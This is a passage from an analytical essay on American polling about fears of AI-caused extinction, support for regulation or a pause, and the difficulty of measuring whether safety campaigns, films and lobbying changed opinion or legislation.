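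SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites a Yahoo News poll from October 2025 in which 53 percent of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. About seven months later, 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The two polls used different wording and sampled different populations, so they can't show whether belief fell over that time.

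Two more polls date from September 2026, a month when AI company staff issued public warnings. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. Seventeen percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) then found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

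| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | Reducing the risk should be a global priority | 70% |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI will probably destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI will probably cause extinction | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
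| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented the Politico result as following warnings from industry figures. The timing is right, but a single poll can't show that the warnings raised the percentage. Comparing the last two rows with YouGov's 45 percent would suggest a rise of about 20 or 30 points in six months, but much of that could come from the softer wording, because "could threaten" is a weaker claim than "will cause".

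The Quinnipiac question also covers human misuse of AI. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. MIRI's argument is about autonomous AI, so some of the 73 percent share its alarm for a different reason.

In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI and found 41 percent concerned that it would end the human race, close to the 45 percent concerned about AI. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should worry about the broader category as about AI alone. The small gap could be sampling error, but naming a danger may also make it easier to imagine.

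Polls that mention only AI also don't show how it compares with other dangers. In 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes, 55 percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

### Support for rules, and how much people care

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, whether or not they fear extinction. In spring 2026, 75 percent told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, and 4 percent wanted less regulation. In September, 86 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

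People are more divided about stopping. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent of respondents chose halting work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that same month that most Americans worry AI will act on its own to harm people but would rather slow its development than stop it. Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown. It was 69 percent in YouGov's April 2023 poll, 51 percent in a poll that the research group Rethink Priorities ran that spring with its own wording, and 48 percent in Politico's 2026 poll.

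In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In October, the figure in an AP-NORC poll was 64 percent (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Different firms ran the two polls, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern had eased.

Few voters who think extinction is likely treat AI as a political priority. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't include AI. About 2 percent thought extinction likely and did include it, or roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, between 5 and 6 percent included it. The published figures are rounded, so these shares are approximate, but expecting extinction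 apparently made voters only slightly more likely to prioritize AI.

Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. In telephone interviews with 1,200 adults in July 2026, less than half a percent named the advancement of computers and technology (Gallup, 2026). The figure had not exceeded 1 percent in any month that year, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that it was still no higher in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. A low figure doesn't mean people are indifferent, since only 1 percent named the environment or climate change in July. But it suggests that few people would choose a candidate based on AI.

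Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until afterward. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI as important to voters as abortion. The break-in evidently didn't have that effect, perhaps because it did no visible harm to ordinary people.

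Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement, the open letter calling for a pause and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose amid news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

That timing supports their advice to start with near-term harms, at least for anyone who wants people to look up regulation. It is weaker evidence about what people believe, because someone who has just watched a half-hour video about extinction may not need to search for the phrase, or may search for "AI 2027" instead. Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. YouGov's series had risen by six points between March and June 2025, but a rise of that size between two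 modest polls was easy to doubt at the time.

### Why outreach can't take credit for the trend

Much of the recovery in YouGov's series came too early for the best-known outreach of 2025 to have caused it. Concern reached 43 percent in June, before 80,000 Hours released its *AI 2027* video in July and MIRI's book came out in September. It rose only two more points by spring 2026, well within the margin of error. The written version of *AI 2027* had appeared in April 2025, so outreach could have contributed to the recovery, but so could the many new AI products released in spring 2025.

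YouGov's other questions suggest that Americans became more negative about AI in general. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in spring 2026. Concern about extinction rose less, though it should have risen most if warnings about extinction had driven the change. It seems more likely that people became more worried about extinction as part of this broader shift.

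Fear for jobs, an obvious rival explanation for rising concern about extinction, doesn't fit every period. In August 2024, 48 percent of employed Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. YouGov found that this share had fallen to 31 percent by June 2025, while concern about extinction was rising. It was back up to 41 percent by spring 2026. Over that later period, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a rise from 56 to 70 percent in the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers now worry that technology will make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

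Other influences on opinion overlap with outreach almost to the day. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slower pace. Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, and *The AI Doc* reached Netflix on the poll's final day. Years of campaigning may have influenced Coxon and made journalists more willing to report his warning, although his resignation wasn't a campaign group's work. Outreach can therefore contribute to events that make its own effect harder to measure.

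Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent oppose it strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats anger about data centres and fear of extinction as separate channels of opposition. If so, politicians can learn little from a local vote against a data centre about what voters think of superintelligence.

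Ordinary polls are also too small to detect the effect of even a very successful video. If each of the 8.9 million views of the *AI 2027* video came from a different American adult, which is far too generous an assumption, about 3.3 percent of adults would have seen it. If it made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to be concerned about extinction, the national figure would rise by a third of a point. Detecting that rise reliably would take one poll before the release and another after it, each of about 350,000 people. YouGov's spring 2026 poll of 1,099 people began four days after *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas, but based on ticket sales from the film's first two weeks, a sample of that size would include, on average, less than one person who had seen it.

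A film can also affect people who never watch it, as *The Day After* apparently did through the controversy over it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss this effect, while a national trend would include it along with every other influence on opinion.

### Designs that could separate the causes

One solution is to stagger a campaign. A group could randomly split 40 similar cities into two halves and advertise in one from January and in the other from April. Residents of both would see the same national news and use the same products, so any gap in opinion between the halves from January to March would be due to the campaign. If the advertisements reached 40 percent of adults and raised their concern by five points, the gap would be two points. Detecting it would take roughly 10,000 respondents in each half, and more if people in the same city tend to be alike, as they usually do.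 This would be expensive, but so is a film like *The AI Doc* or a national advertising campaign.

Surveys around a release date are cheaper. Pollsters could have asked several hundred Americans a day, for two weeks before and after *The AI Doc* reached Netflix, how concerned they were about AI and whether they subscribed to Netflix. Subscribers and non-subscribers were exposed to the same news that September, but only subscribers could easily watch the film on Netflix. A larger rise in concern among subscribers would be evidence that the film had an effect, but not conclusive evidence, since subscribers are younger on average and may react differently to the same news.

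Jacobsen's method would also work for messages to representatives, because a tool for emailing them needs the sender's approximate location. ControlAI could compare the number of messages sent from areas near the 786 cinemas that showed the film with the number from areas further away, before and after it opened. This would measure people's behaviour without a survey.

### From opinion to legislation

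To explain why salience matters for policy, Trippenbach and colleagues cite research which found that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when the public pays little attention to an issue. They expect this to favour the technology industry in Washington. Campaigns that raised the salience of civil rights, climate change and gun rights got those issues onto the political agenda. They also point to a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a policy change since 1945. The count shows that such groups can succeed, but their odds cannot be estimated without knowing how many others tried and failed.

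ControlAI has tried to reach legislators directly as well as through voters. Its staff briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and by its own account about a third of them then backed its campaign publicly. The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 legislators had signed up to the campaign, including members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. That is about 6 percent of the roughly 1,700 people who sit in Parliament and the devolved legislatures.

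A legislator's public signature is much closer to policy than a YouTube view, and anyone can check it against the published list. But the success rate of one in three excludes legislators who turned down a meeting. The statement mentions the extinction risk but calls only for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which is less than ControlAI's warnings might suggest. The governing Labour Party had already promised such rules in its manifesto, and some signatories may have agreed with the statement before ControlAI contacted them. To find out how many it persuaded, ControlAI could randomly choose half of a list of uncommitted members, invite only that half to meetings, and compare how many in each half had signed or spoken in favour a year later.

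ControlAI also counts messages to representatives, such as the at least 2,000 emails that followed the Siliconversations video. This count shows that viewers acted, but it doesn't measure how many legislators noticed, replied or changed their position. Legislative offices often discount identical template emails. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported ControlAI's viewing figures but did not report any change in law that the group attributes to its videos.

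The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 members of the public signed it within weeks. Less than a year later, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban such development, Blaze Media reported. President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race.

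Sanders's bill is probably the clearest case of a demand from AI safety groups becoming a legislative proposal. He had appeared in a viral video with Jeffrey Ladish, so he had at least heard the argument from a campaigner. But he had also warned for some time that AI would destroy jobs and enrich a few billionaires, so he might have proposed strict limits anyway. Historians could look for earlier drafts of the bill and records of meetings, and interview his staff. If one of these groups supplied the bill's definition of superintelligence, that would be strong evidence of the group's influence. The president opposes the bill, and it is a long way from becoming law.

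Public opinion may have done more to block laws than to pass them. The Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and Leicht thinks this was partly because senators believed voters opposed it. The public was more divided in spring 2026, when YouGov found 40 percent against letting the federal government block such laws, 31 percent in favour and 30 percent unsure. Either the senators overestimated the public's opposition or other people, such as state governors, had more influence on them.

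### Money, violence and party

The industry's allies have responded with both arguments and money. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The Inquirer reported that David Sacks has since launched his own AI super PAC. Trippenbach and colleagues see a precedent in the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on American elections to get friendlier legislators.

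Such spending suggests that the industry takes the threat of regulation seriously, though it doesn't show that outreach created it. The committees accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and of helping Anthropic. Anthropic replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Kokotajlo answers that advocates aren't trying to help the laboratories, which is easier to believe of groups that want to close every laboratory.

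The attack on Sam Altman's home let opponents make a more serious charge, that talk of extinction incites violence. Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone could conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Yudkowsky has argued since 2023 that violence by individuals would be wrong, and also useless because other companies and countries would carry on and only an international agreement could stop them all. His argument that violence would be useless follows from his theory of the danger, which makes it more convincing than a routine condemnation. But it may not reach someone who has seen only a short clip of the warning.

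Critics of the rhetoric also have to say which statements they object to. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk with nuclear war, so merely claiming that AI might cause extinction doesn't distinguish the doomers from their accusers. Telling people that named executives are about to murder their children would be different. Campaigners could reasonably avoid such language and give frightened people something lawful to do.

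Democrats and Republicans have so far disagreed less about the risk from AI than about climate change. In August 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Inquirer that AI is "the only issue" that unites people as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders.

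In Politico's 2026 poll, 17 percent of people on the left and the same share on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, and Talking Points Memo, a liberal one, both read the poll as showing little difference between the parties, but more people on the left saw at least a moderate risk (72 percent, compared with 61 percent on the right). The gap on policy was larger, with 58 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right in favour of a pause. The 2023 poll asked a different question, so these figures don't prove that the parties have moved apart, though they are consistent with an early split.

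On the right, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted development to continue. Voters often follow their party's leaders on subjects they haven't thought much about, and Trump has come out against a ban. If Republican support for a pause falls while Democratic support holds, campaigners will lose some of the advantage that Cumming describes, even if the national average barely changes.
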